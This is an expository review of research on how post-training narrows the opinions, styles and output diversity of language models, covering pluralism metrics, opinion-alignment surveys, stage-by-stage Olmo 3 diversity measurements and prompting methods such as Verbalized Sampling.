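*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced terms for different kinds of variety in the opinions a model expresses. A model has **distributional pluralism** if its answers, over many samples, divide among opinions in the same proportions as some population does. It has **Overton pluralism** if a single answer includes all the reasonable views, meaning those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a large part of the population agrees with. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that public debate treats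 as acceptable. Suppose 55% of a town supports a ban on leaf blowers and 45% opposes it. A model that supports the ban in 55% of its replies and opposes it in the rest has distributional pluralism. A model that sets out both cases in every reply has Overton pluralism, although all its replies are alike.

### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

Post-training seems to replace distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, the base model with example answers in its prompt (Lin and colleagues' method), and Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. They sampled five answers to each of 434 contested questions, and GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

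The base model usually answered with a plain "yes" or "no" and rarely with "both", while the chat model usually answered "both". The chat model's stance was also much more consistent across its five answers. Adding example answers to the prompt made the base model more consistent too, so an increase in consistency doesn't require preference training.

Five answers per question give only a rough measure of consistency. With four labels, the answers can split in only six ways, from all five having the same label (an entropy of 0) to two having one label and one having each of the others (1.33). A model that answers "both" 80% of the time would give five "both" answers to about a third of the questions, and would look perfectly consistent on those. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rarer stances less likely to appear in all three versions.

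The result is partly due to length, because the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's and so had far more room for a second point of view.

Lake and colleagues then tested whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. For each chat answer, they drew five answers from the base model and measured in two ways how much of their content the chat answer covered. The first measure was the number of words the two answers shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The second was a rating from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4, of how fully the chat answer covered the base answer's information. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. On 50 open-ended questions from a separate dataset, the base answers with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated the chat answer. Lake and colleagues conclude that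 training removed little of value.

The word-overlap score is weak evidence for this. If a base answer uses 30 different words and a chat answer uses the same 30 and 170 others, the score is only 0.15, although nothing is missing. Short answers therefore get low coverage scores, and they may also seem less helpful. GPT-4's coverage ratings avoid this problem. But if GPT-4 rates blunt, one-sided answers as unhelpful, then the loss of such answers counts as the removal of bad content, which a study of stance can't take for granted.

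The last experiment tested whether prompting could make the base model write like the chat model. Lake and colleagues drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one that shared the most words with a chat answer. With their best prompt, the average similarity was 0.31 on the contested questions and 0.33 on the open-ended ones, compared with 0.36 and 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. The base model could therefore produce answers nearly as close to the chat model's as the chat model's were to one another.

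That comparison favours the base model, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average. The best prompt also contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate. So the experiment shows that the base model can write a balanced answer when the prompt supplies the points, but not that it would produce the same points without that help. It also doesn't test whether the chat model can still give the base model's plain "yes" or "no".

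All these results come from English questions and models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. GPT-4 did most of the judging.

### Do people find their views in a balanced answer?

An answer can mention an opinion without satisfying anyone who holds it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, object that Lake and colleagues' yes-or-no questions are unrealistic, and they measure coverage by asking people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics, family, work and religion. Each of 1,208 Americans took three of the questions and did three things for each:

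1. They wrote down their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented that view.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints whose holders rate the answer 4 or higher}}{\text{number of viewpoints on the question}}$$

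Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Average coverage rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, because the models together covered many views that each one alone left out.

Gun control is an extreme case. The participants fell into six groups by viewpoint, and the largest, about 61%, wanted stricter laws. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two, and 66% of the participants held one of those two.

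A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. An imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52. Seven of the eight real models scored lower, so they often failed to satisfy even the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups are noisier, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Alternatively, balanced answers may leave the majority feeling half represented. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

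The groups also divide opinion much more finely than into two sides. The 15 political questions produced an average of almost ten groups each, and people approved of 49% of the statements they read from outside their own group. Some of the uncovered groups probably differ from a covered one only in emphasis, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a model left out 60% of the arguments.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a coverage score for pluralism also needs a check on validity, meaning that the views in an answer should be ones that people actually hold or consider defensible. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by listing every position it can generate, without making its answer more pluralistic.

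Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage of viewpoints with an earlier survey in which people rated how politically slanted the same models seemed. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. However, the comparison includes only seven models, and unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time. The link is still plausible, because a bland answer can seem neutral while leaving out most opinions.

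For three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the ratings in place of human participants. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. Such predictions can be far from the human ratings for a single model. The same method gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33, the highest predicted score of the original eight, but its score from human ratings was 0.23, close to the bottom.

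OvertonBench doesn't include any base models, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered coverage. Together with Lake and colleagues' results, it suggests that a balanced answer preserves the main arguments but replaces the separate opinions with one standard text. Asking again won't reveal the missing views if every new sample is much the same. A direct test would have people with different views rate five base-model answers and five assistant answers to the same question, and count how many views each set covers.

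### Which groups do the opinions resemble?

Research on the first kind of change, where one side takes over, began mostly with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and compared the results with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from the model and rescaled them to add up to 1. Their measure of agreement on a question with $N$ ordered options is

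$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. Answers from OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

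| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Agreement fell for every group, including liberals, and fell most for the very conservative. The model moved closer to liberals only relative to other groups.

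The reason is that text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 0.99. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which is higher than his rating among Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a collapse to the most common view of liberals and moderates. The model's lean also varied by topic, and on religion it agreed most with conservatives.

The agreement score favours models that spread their answers across the options. Suppose a group divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that always picks the group's favourite scores 0.67, while a model that picks at random scores 0.83. A base model can therefore seem more representative than an assistant merely because its choice of answer letter is less certain.

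Only one of the two models had any post-training, and they may also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not published. Some of the other models that Santurkar and colleagues class as "human feedback" models had only supervised training. These results are evidence that post-trained models expressed different opinions from base models in 2023, but they don't isolate the effect of preference training.

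### Does multiple choice predict free text?

A multiple-choice test can hide two of the three changes, because it often has no option for "both sides" and discourages the model from declining. In Santurkar and colleagues' test, models that developers had trained to avoid taking sides refused to answer as little as 1% or 2% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 100% can also exaggerate a preference. If a model gives 95% of its probability to opening with "This is a complex issue", 4.95% to option B and 0.05% to the other letters, B's share after rescaling is 99%.

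*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews earlier comparisons of the formats and finds that they disagree about the direction of the error. In one study, answers were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects became stronger once the model could answer freely. In a spot check of GPT-4, five of six free-text answers were balanced. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes that comparisons with demographic groups become highly problematic if the corrected answers are random. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a different order and report that their findings held.

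Models may also agree with whatever statement they read, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) supplements its five-point agreement scale with open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use assistants.

Questionnaires and role-play give similar results for a model's broad political direction. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of statements to agree or disagree with, and placed all eight of its models on the economic left and the socially liberal side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns, and seven of its eight models came out left of centre. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but not clearly different from zero. The two studies tested different models, so the agreement is only rough. It also gives little information about how often a model takes a side, which a multiple-choice test can measure only if its options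 allow for balance and refusal.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of base and post-trained models answer 59 Pew questions about the economy as if they were survey participants, using their own words instead of answer letters. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the four original options. The table shows the total variation distance between the models' answers and those of real people, averaged over seven conditions, six of which named a group such as Republicans. Choosing options at random would give 0.27.

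| Model | Base, playing participants | Post-trained, playing participants | Base, estimating percentages | Post-trained, estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

When they played participants, the base models came closer to real opinion in every pair. They were barely better than random choice by this measure, but clearly better on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses, so their advantage doesn't come only from answering almost at random. *SimBench* (2025) finds a related pattern, with base models predicting human answers better where people disagree and instruction-tuned models doing better where people mostly agree.

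The last two columns come from a different task, in which Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The post-trained models did better than the base models in two of the three pairs. Post-training had therefore not erased the models' information about the range of opinion, even though their own answers no longer reflected that range. The base models were given an interview transcript and the post-trained models an instruction, so part of the gap in the first task may come from the difference in prompts.

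*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measures differences between simulated people rather than opinions on issues. In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they associated with a word. If two people's answers differ from each other more than each person's own two answers do, the two people probably have different associations. In the other task, the simulated people judged which of two politicians, or which of two animals, was more like a third.

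Preference-trained models usually showed less of this diversity than the models they were paired with, though the Gemma pair was a partial exception. The effect was small. In the colour task, the difference was about 0.5 points on a scale where people scored 15.8, and no model came near that score. In the similarity task, the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of a word fell by about 8 percentage points. People were much more divided over politicians than over animals, but the models generally did not show this difference.

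Only some of the five pairs isolate preference training. Tülu 2 and its DPO version do, but Tülu 2 gave too many invalid answers in the colour task. Starling was made by further preference training of OpenChat, which had already been through a form of reinforcement learning. The two Zephyr models and their partners were separate fine-tunes of the same base models, so their SFT data may differ as well. Llama 2 Chat's partner was a base model. All the models had 7 billion parameters. The evidence about stance is also indirect, because judging two senators to be alike doesn't mean agreeing with either.

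### Stance before and after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through each stage of training. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, and reworded statements as questions where necessary. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The researchers sampled five free-text answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, its labels matched the researchers' 92% of the time.

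SFT changed stances early and sometimes by a lot. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions, raised that share by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. The model evidently learned the stance of the example answers as well as their style.

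Bhatia and colleagues then used the same dataset, UltraFeedback, for three kinds of preference training: RLHF with PPO, DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model). The table shows the percentage-point changes in the order support / neutral / oppose.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
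| Climate change | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

The paper describes these changes as minimal, which fits some of them better than others. Users would notice a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change. The neutral share fell in all nine cases, so preference training made these models more willing to take a side. PPO and SimPO moved answers towards support, while DPO moved them mostly towards opposition on immigration and climate change.

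This seems to contradict the move towards "both" in Lake and colleagues' study. But that study compared a base model with a finished assistant, and SFT alone can produce a large rise in neutral answers. The label "neutral" may also cover balanced answers and refusals to take a position, so the table doesn't show which became rarer.

One reason stances shift less is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets take nearly the same stances. If stance doesn't affect the reward, the formula for the best RLHF model predicts no change in the relative odds of two answers that differ only in stance. Stance can still shift if it correlates with something judges reward, such as detail or confidence. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed clearly in their values, preference training did change the stances that SFT had set.

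*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political stance of Olmo 3 7B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. It used 239 statements, such as a call for free childcare, from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, including negated ones, and the model answered every version 30 times. The score runs from −1 for constant opposition to a policy to +1 for constant support, with 0 for an even split.

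Olmo 3's stances kept the same direction at every training stage and changed only in strength. At each stage it favoured a larger welfare state and environmental protection, for example, and opposed restricting migration. The base model's stances were weak, and on two of the eight policy areas they were not clearly different from zero. But base models follow instructions poorly, and a model that answers inconsistently scores near zero whatever its leaning. Some of the apparent strengthening may therefore reflect better instruction-following rather than a change of opinion.

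The training data also leaned left. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the base model's data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data, although only about 2% of the DPO documents were political. Across the eight policy areas, the stances in the data and in the model correlated at 0.91 or higher at each stage. A correlation over eight areas can't establish that the data caused the model's stances. The DPO ratio is especially hard to interpret because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses. If both responses in a pair lean left, the pair adds to the count but need not push the model further left.

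## Which training stage causes the change, and how much of it removes errors?

In the Olmo 3 models, SFT causes most of the loss of variety during post-training, and preference training causes a smaller part. The balance depends on the training data, which is one reason earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Tone has no correct answer, so separating mistakes from other lost variety would require first deciding which tones are acceptable.

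### Why the first and last models are not enough

For any fixed response, the change from base model to finished assistant is the sum of the changes at each stage:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}$$

Comparing the base model with the finished one shows only the total change. If the share of blunt replies falls from 30% to 1%, SFT may have cut it to 2% and left little for preference training to change, or SFT may have cut it only to 28% and preference training did the rest. Only a test of the checkpoint saved between the two stages would show which happened.

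Outsiders can also get a model's history wrong. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early online essay, compared a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model from OpenAI. It first used davinci as the base model, but readers pointed out that the correct one was code-davinci-002. The RLHF model didn't show the fixation on the number 97 that an earlier post had reported. The essay tried only four prompts, too few to rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse, but it gave an early reason not to assume that RLHF caused every loss of variety in an assistant.

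### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss of diversity through 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and most had about 500 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 16 times with the same decoder settings. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning, then mainly measured the embedding distance between final answers to the same prompt.

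The checkpoints follow three routes from one base model:

- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- **Instruct** went through the same kinds of stages, but it answers without reasoning first, and its SFT examples came from several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
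- **RL-Zero** had reinforcement learning only, in six versions with different rewards.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. PRISM, the collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, is the task closest to questions of stance.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
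| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

On PRISM, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of about 4.6, meaning they were as varied as 4.6 completely different answers. The finished Think and Instruct models both scored 1.6. SFT accounts for most of that drop in both models. DPO's large average effect on Instruct comes mainly from news summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting program output. Across the four most open-ended tasks (PRISM, stories, general instructions and real user requests), SFT reduced Instruct's diversity by about 56 points and DPO by about 9.

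However, measuring each stage's loss as a percentage of the base model's variety understates the effect of later stages, which start with less variety to remove. After SFT, Instruct had only 35% of its original variety left on PRISM, and DPO removed 11 of those 35 percentage points, almost a third. For Think, DPO removed about a tenth of what remained.

The same answers show a different pattern on the contradiction measure, where a score above 1 means that answers to the same question contradict each other more than they support each other. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, and the finished Think and Instruct models scored 1.04 and 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike in meaning but still contradicted each other more than they supported each other. The researchers could not tell whether the model was keeping several positions open or was just inconsistent. All of Instruct's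 drop happened by the end of SFT, when it scored 0.93. DPO then raised the score slightly, to 0.97.

The 93% for RL-Zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that still answers much as it did before will keep its variety, and these models' open-ended answers hardly improved on the base model's. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, and their PRISM answers 52% to 63% of the time. It preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' PRISM answers over 90% of the time. Most of the RL-Zero versions were also trained on narrow rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, so the result doesn't carry over to RLHF.

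To test whether Think's answers are alike only because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion each time, the researchers gave the model an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer directly. On PRISM, the average distance between answers rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the loss of variety comes from the trained weights, not from reasoning first. The results for summaries of Reddit posts fit this conclusion less well. Without reasoning, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although the summaries also got much worse.

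### Why Instruct is hard to interpret

Instruct's SFT started not from the base model but from Think after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct's SFT restored 24 points of variety, DPO then removed 23, and the final stage removed another 5.

So the −38 in the table doesn't measure what Instruct's data would do to a base model. The gain of 24 points may come from the broader set of examples. It may also come from retraining an already narrowed model to answer in a new format, which could reverse some of the narrowing whatever the examples contained. A cleaner experiment would train the base model directly on each dataset, keep the format and number of examples fixed, and vary only how many models wrote the examples.

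Some of the variety that DPO removed from Instruct also had little value. After SFT, a judge preferred Instruct's news summaries to the human-written ones 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model. DPO raised Instruct's figure to 95% and reduced variety on that task by 53 points.

### How much depends on the training data?

Karouzos and his co-authors suspect that Think lost so much at SFT because its two teachers write alike and the model learned to copy them. Their comparison can't prove this, since the Think and Instruct data differ in many ways besides the number of teachers. Other work also links the loss to uniform training data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on machine-written text from diverse sources can reduce the collapse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety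 in meaning to SFT data that are much more uniform than pretraining text, and finds that the loss is worse in larger models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked directly at tone, as well as variety, in a second study, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on one kind of text, such as Reddit posts, and tested them on another, such as news articles. They measured variety in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, again with 16 samples for each of 500 prompts. The average embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit users' own summaries and 0.24 with DPO on human preferences. Preference training can therefore remove about half of a model's variety when the model still has plenty after SFT.

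Other versions learned from a larger teacher model, which wrote their SFT examples. Their preference pairs always marked the teacher's summary as better than the human-written one. The distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with DPO and similar methods, but stayed at 0.22 and 0.25 with PPO and GRPO, which train the model on its own samples.

The DPO model that learned from Reddit users and human preferences wrote an opinionated summary about food fads, an enthusiastic one about a Greek island and a matter-of-fact one about football. The version that learned from the teacher began all three summaries with "The article discusses" and then reported what the author advises, describes or cites. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of its summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but only about 0.2% of the human ones. On news articles, the judge model chose the teacher-trained DPO model's summaries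 over the human ones 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the Reddit-trained model's. These win rates alone would have shown an improvement without revealing the change in tone.

The teacher's text was used in both SFT and preference training, so this experiment shows that the data had an influence but not how much of it came from each stage. Dierking and colleagues used different methods to train models towards the same goal, which was to favour one side in everyday decisions where two values conflict, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side increasingly dominant in the models' default answers, even on topics left out of the training. With SFT, this happened on nearly all test questions well before the model had gone through the full training data once.

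One-sided data can therefore narrow a model's default stance under any of these methods. The experiment doesn't show which method narrows it most, because Dierking and colleagues had no common scale for the strength of training and tested DPO and RLHF on different models.

### Why earlier studies blamed RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B. The study sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, at temperature 1, and measured their variety using word sequences, embeddings and contradictions. Outputs for the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after SFT. By some measures, even outputs for different prompts became more alike. However, the RLHF models performed better on kinds of text that they had not seen in training.

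This is good evidence that RLHF reduces variety, and it fits the Olmo 3 results better than it first seems to. Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT model, so their comparison excludes any variety lost between the base model and SFT. Their summarisation models also learned from about 120,000 summaries by Reddit users. Thousands of people write in more ways than two language models do, so SFT on their text probably left more variety for RLHF to remove.

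*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measures every step of a controlled training sequence. It distinguishes the spread of probability over the next token from the variety of whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model can spread probability over many next words and still make the same point every time. Researchers who measure next-token entropy and researchers who compare finished answers can therefore attribute changes in the same model to different training stages, and both be right.

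The stage at which diversity falls also depends on the task. Karouzos and his co-authors cite O'Mahony and colleagues as finding a collapse at the reward stage in creative tasks, and a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues as finding the steepest fall at DPO in stories. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) places the loss in reasoning tasks at SFT. As SFT improved a model's first attempt, its chance of solving a problem in many attempts fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

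The answer can also change with model size. Yang and colleagues found that in OLMo 2, SFT had the larger effect in the 7B model and DPO in the 13B model, so no single percentage can describe how preference training affects variety in general.

### How much of the lost variety was mistakes?

If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum and nine are wrong, losing those nine is an improvement. To separate this from real narrowing, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers. $D_a$ is the average embedding distance between all the answers to a prompt, and $D_c$ is the average distance between the correct ones only. The part of the drop that persists among correct answers is

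$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

The paper reports that 83.4% of the lost variety on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements such as a fixed format, was among answers that already met the requirements. The share among correct answers was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on another programming test, HumanEval. By these figures, most of the variety lost on MBPP was among programs that didn't work.

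The paper's averages for the finished models suggest a smaller contrast between MBPP and IFEval. On MBPP, the distance between all programs fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, a drop of 0.202. Between correct programs, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, which is 65% of the first drop. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct. On IFEval, the figures are 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct. These are still higher than on MBPP, but on these numbers most of the loss on MBPP was also real narrowing rather than the removal of errors.

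$D_c$ is also hard to compare between models because it can only be calculated for prompts with at least two correct answers. Only about a fifth of the base model's MBPP programs were correct, so its average leaves out many problems it could not solve, while the trained models' averages include some of them. If harder problems allow more or fewer kinds of solution, part of the difference in $D_c$ comes from the problems rather than the training.

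Losing variety among correct answers can make it less useful to sample a model several times. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the mathematics version of RL-Zero both got about 49% right on the first try, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

### Counting only good answers

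Shypula and colleagues argue for counting variety only among outputs of acceptable quality. They tested this idea on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. They considered a program valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and they counted two valid programs as the same if their outputs always matched. By this measure, the preference-trained models had more variety than the SFT models, but only because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models' output was more repetitive.

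Stories have no test inputs, so a judge model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The score for a pair of stories is

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

with every rating between 0 and 1. Suppose that two stories by an SFT model have a quality of 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.2, and two by a preference-trained model have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6. The scores are 0.20 and 0.32. The second pair wins although its stories differ only half as much.

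So a gain in usable variety doesn't conflict with the loss of variety in Olmo 3, because the two results count different things. Karouzos and his co-authors also found that a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's at least 97% of the time, though the stories lost 63% of their variety. That loss matters little to someone who wants one good story but may matter a lot to someone who wants ten different ones.

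### Why tone has no such split

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a reply should have been blunt. Suppose a base model's replies to the leaf blower question are 30% warm, 30% blunt, 20% formal and 20% gibberish, and after training they are 60% warm and 40% formal. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two random replies belong to different categories. It falls 26 points, from 74% to 48%.

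For the same set of replies, the method from the checkable tasks gives different results depending on whether the judge accepts blunt ones. If every readable reply is acceptable, the base model's acceptable replies differ 66% of the time, so 18 of the 26 points of lost variety remain and about two thirds of the loss is real narrowing. If the judge considers blunt replies bad, only the warm and formal ones are acceptable. Those were already in a 3 to 2 ratio before training, their variety was 48% both before and after, and none of the loss is narrowing.

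A judge model that has itself been through preference training may prefer warm replies because its own training rewarded them too. It would then classify the blunt replies that training removed as errors. On PRISM, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished Instruct model's answers to the base model's 91% of the time. That win rate counts each preference as an improvement, whether the base model's answer was confused or off the point, or was sensible but written in a manner the judge liked less.

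## Can a model still produce the rarer styles and views when asked?

Usually it can. A preference-trained model that gives nearly the same answer every time will often give quite different ones when the prompt asks for several. But training that pushes a model towards one side of a question can make it stop following requests for the other side. In the main experiment on this effect, another round of training restored most of the lost ability.

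### What a successful request shows

Suppose a model almost never answers the leaf blower question bluntly, but does so whenever the prompt adds "be blunt". In that case, training has changed the model's default style without removing its ability to write bluntly, since those two words don't describe how to do it.

The argument gets weaker as the prompt gets longer. A prompt with ten blunt answers to similar questions supplies the style, so the model may only be copying it. In Lake and colleagues' experiment, for example, the base model came closest to the assistant's answers when its prompt summarised the answer it was supposed to imitate.

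If one prompt reliably gets a model to write bluntly, the model can still produce that style. A failed request is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to write bluntly, it may be able to but refuse, or the instruction may be too weak and another wording would have worked. Testing more prompts can rule out some wordings, but never all of them.

### Asking for several answers at once

In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three times in a row about a woman called Elara leaving a man called Liam. When the prompt asked for several stories with a probability for each, the model wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. The paper's prompt asks for five responses, each with a probability, either from the full range or only from responses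 with a probability below 0.10.

They blame the repetition partly on **typicality bias**, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar, predictable text. As a measure of how typical a response is, they use its log-probability under the reference model. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best RLHF model gives

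$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Before training, a model might tell three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Without typicality bias, training would not change these probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$ they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and with $\gamma = 5$ the first rises to 97% and the third falls to about one in 8,000.

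Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from the preference dataset HelpSteer. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, and raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but the pairs match only on correctness. If clearer writing is also more predictable, some of the apparent bias is a preference for clarity.

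The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they are based on the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. At $\beta = 0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give a $\gamma$ of 6.7 if it applied to the whole response, but only about 1.06 if it applied to the average over a 100-token response. So the bias is real, but it is uncertain how much it contributes to the loss of variety.

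The remedy doesn't depend on that explanation. On poems, stories and jokes, the prompt raised the average embedding distance between responses by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
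| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds little benefit from asking for the probabilities. It used simple questions with many right answers and measured the share of those answers a model found in 100 attempts. GPT-4o found 92.8% with a plain request for all answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8B Llama model found 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

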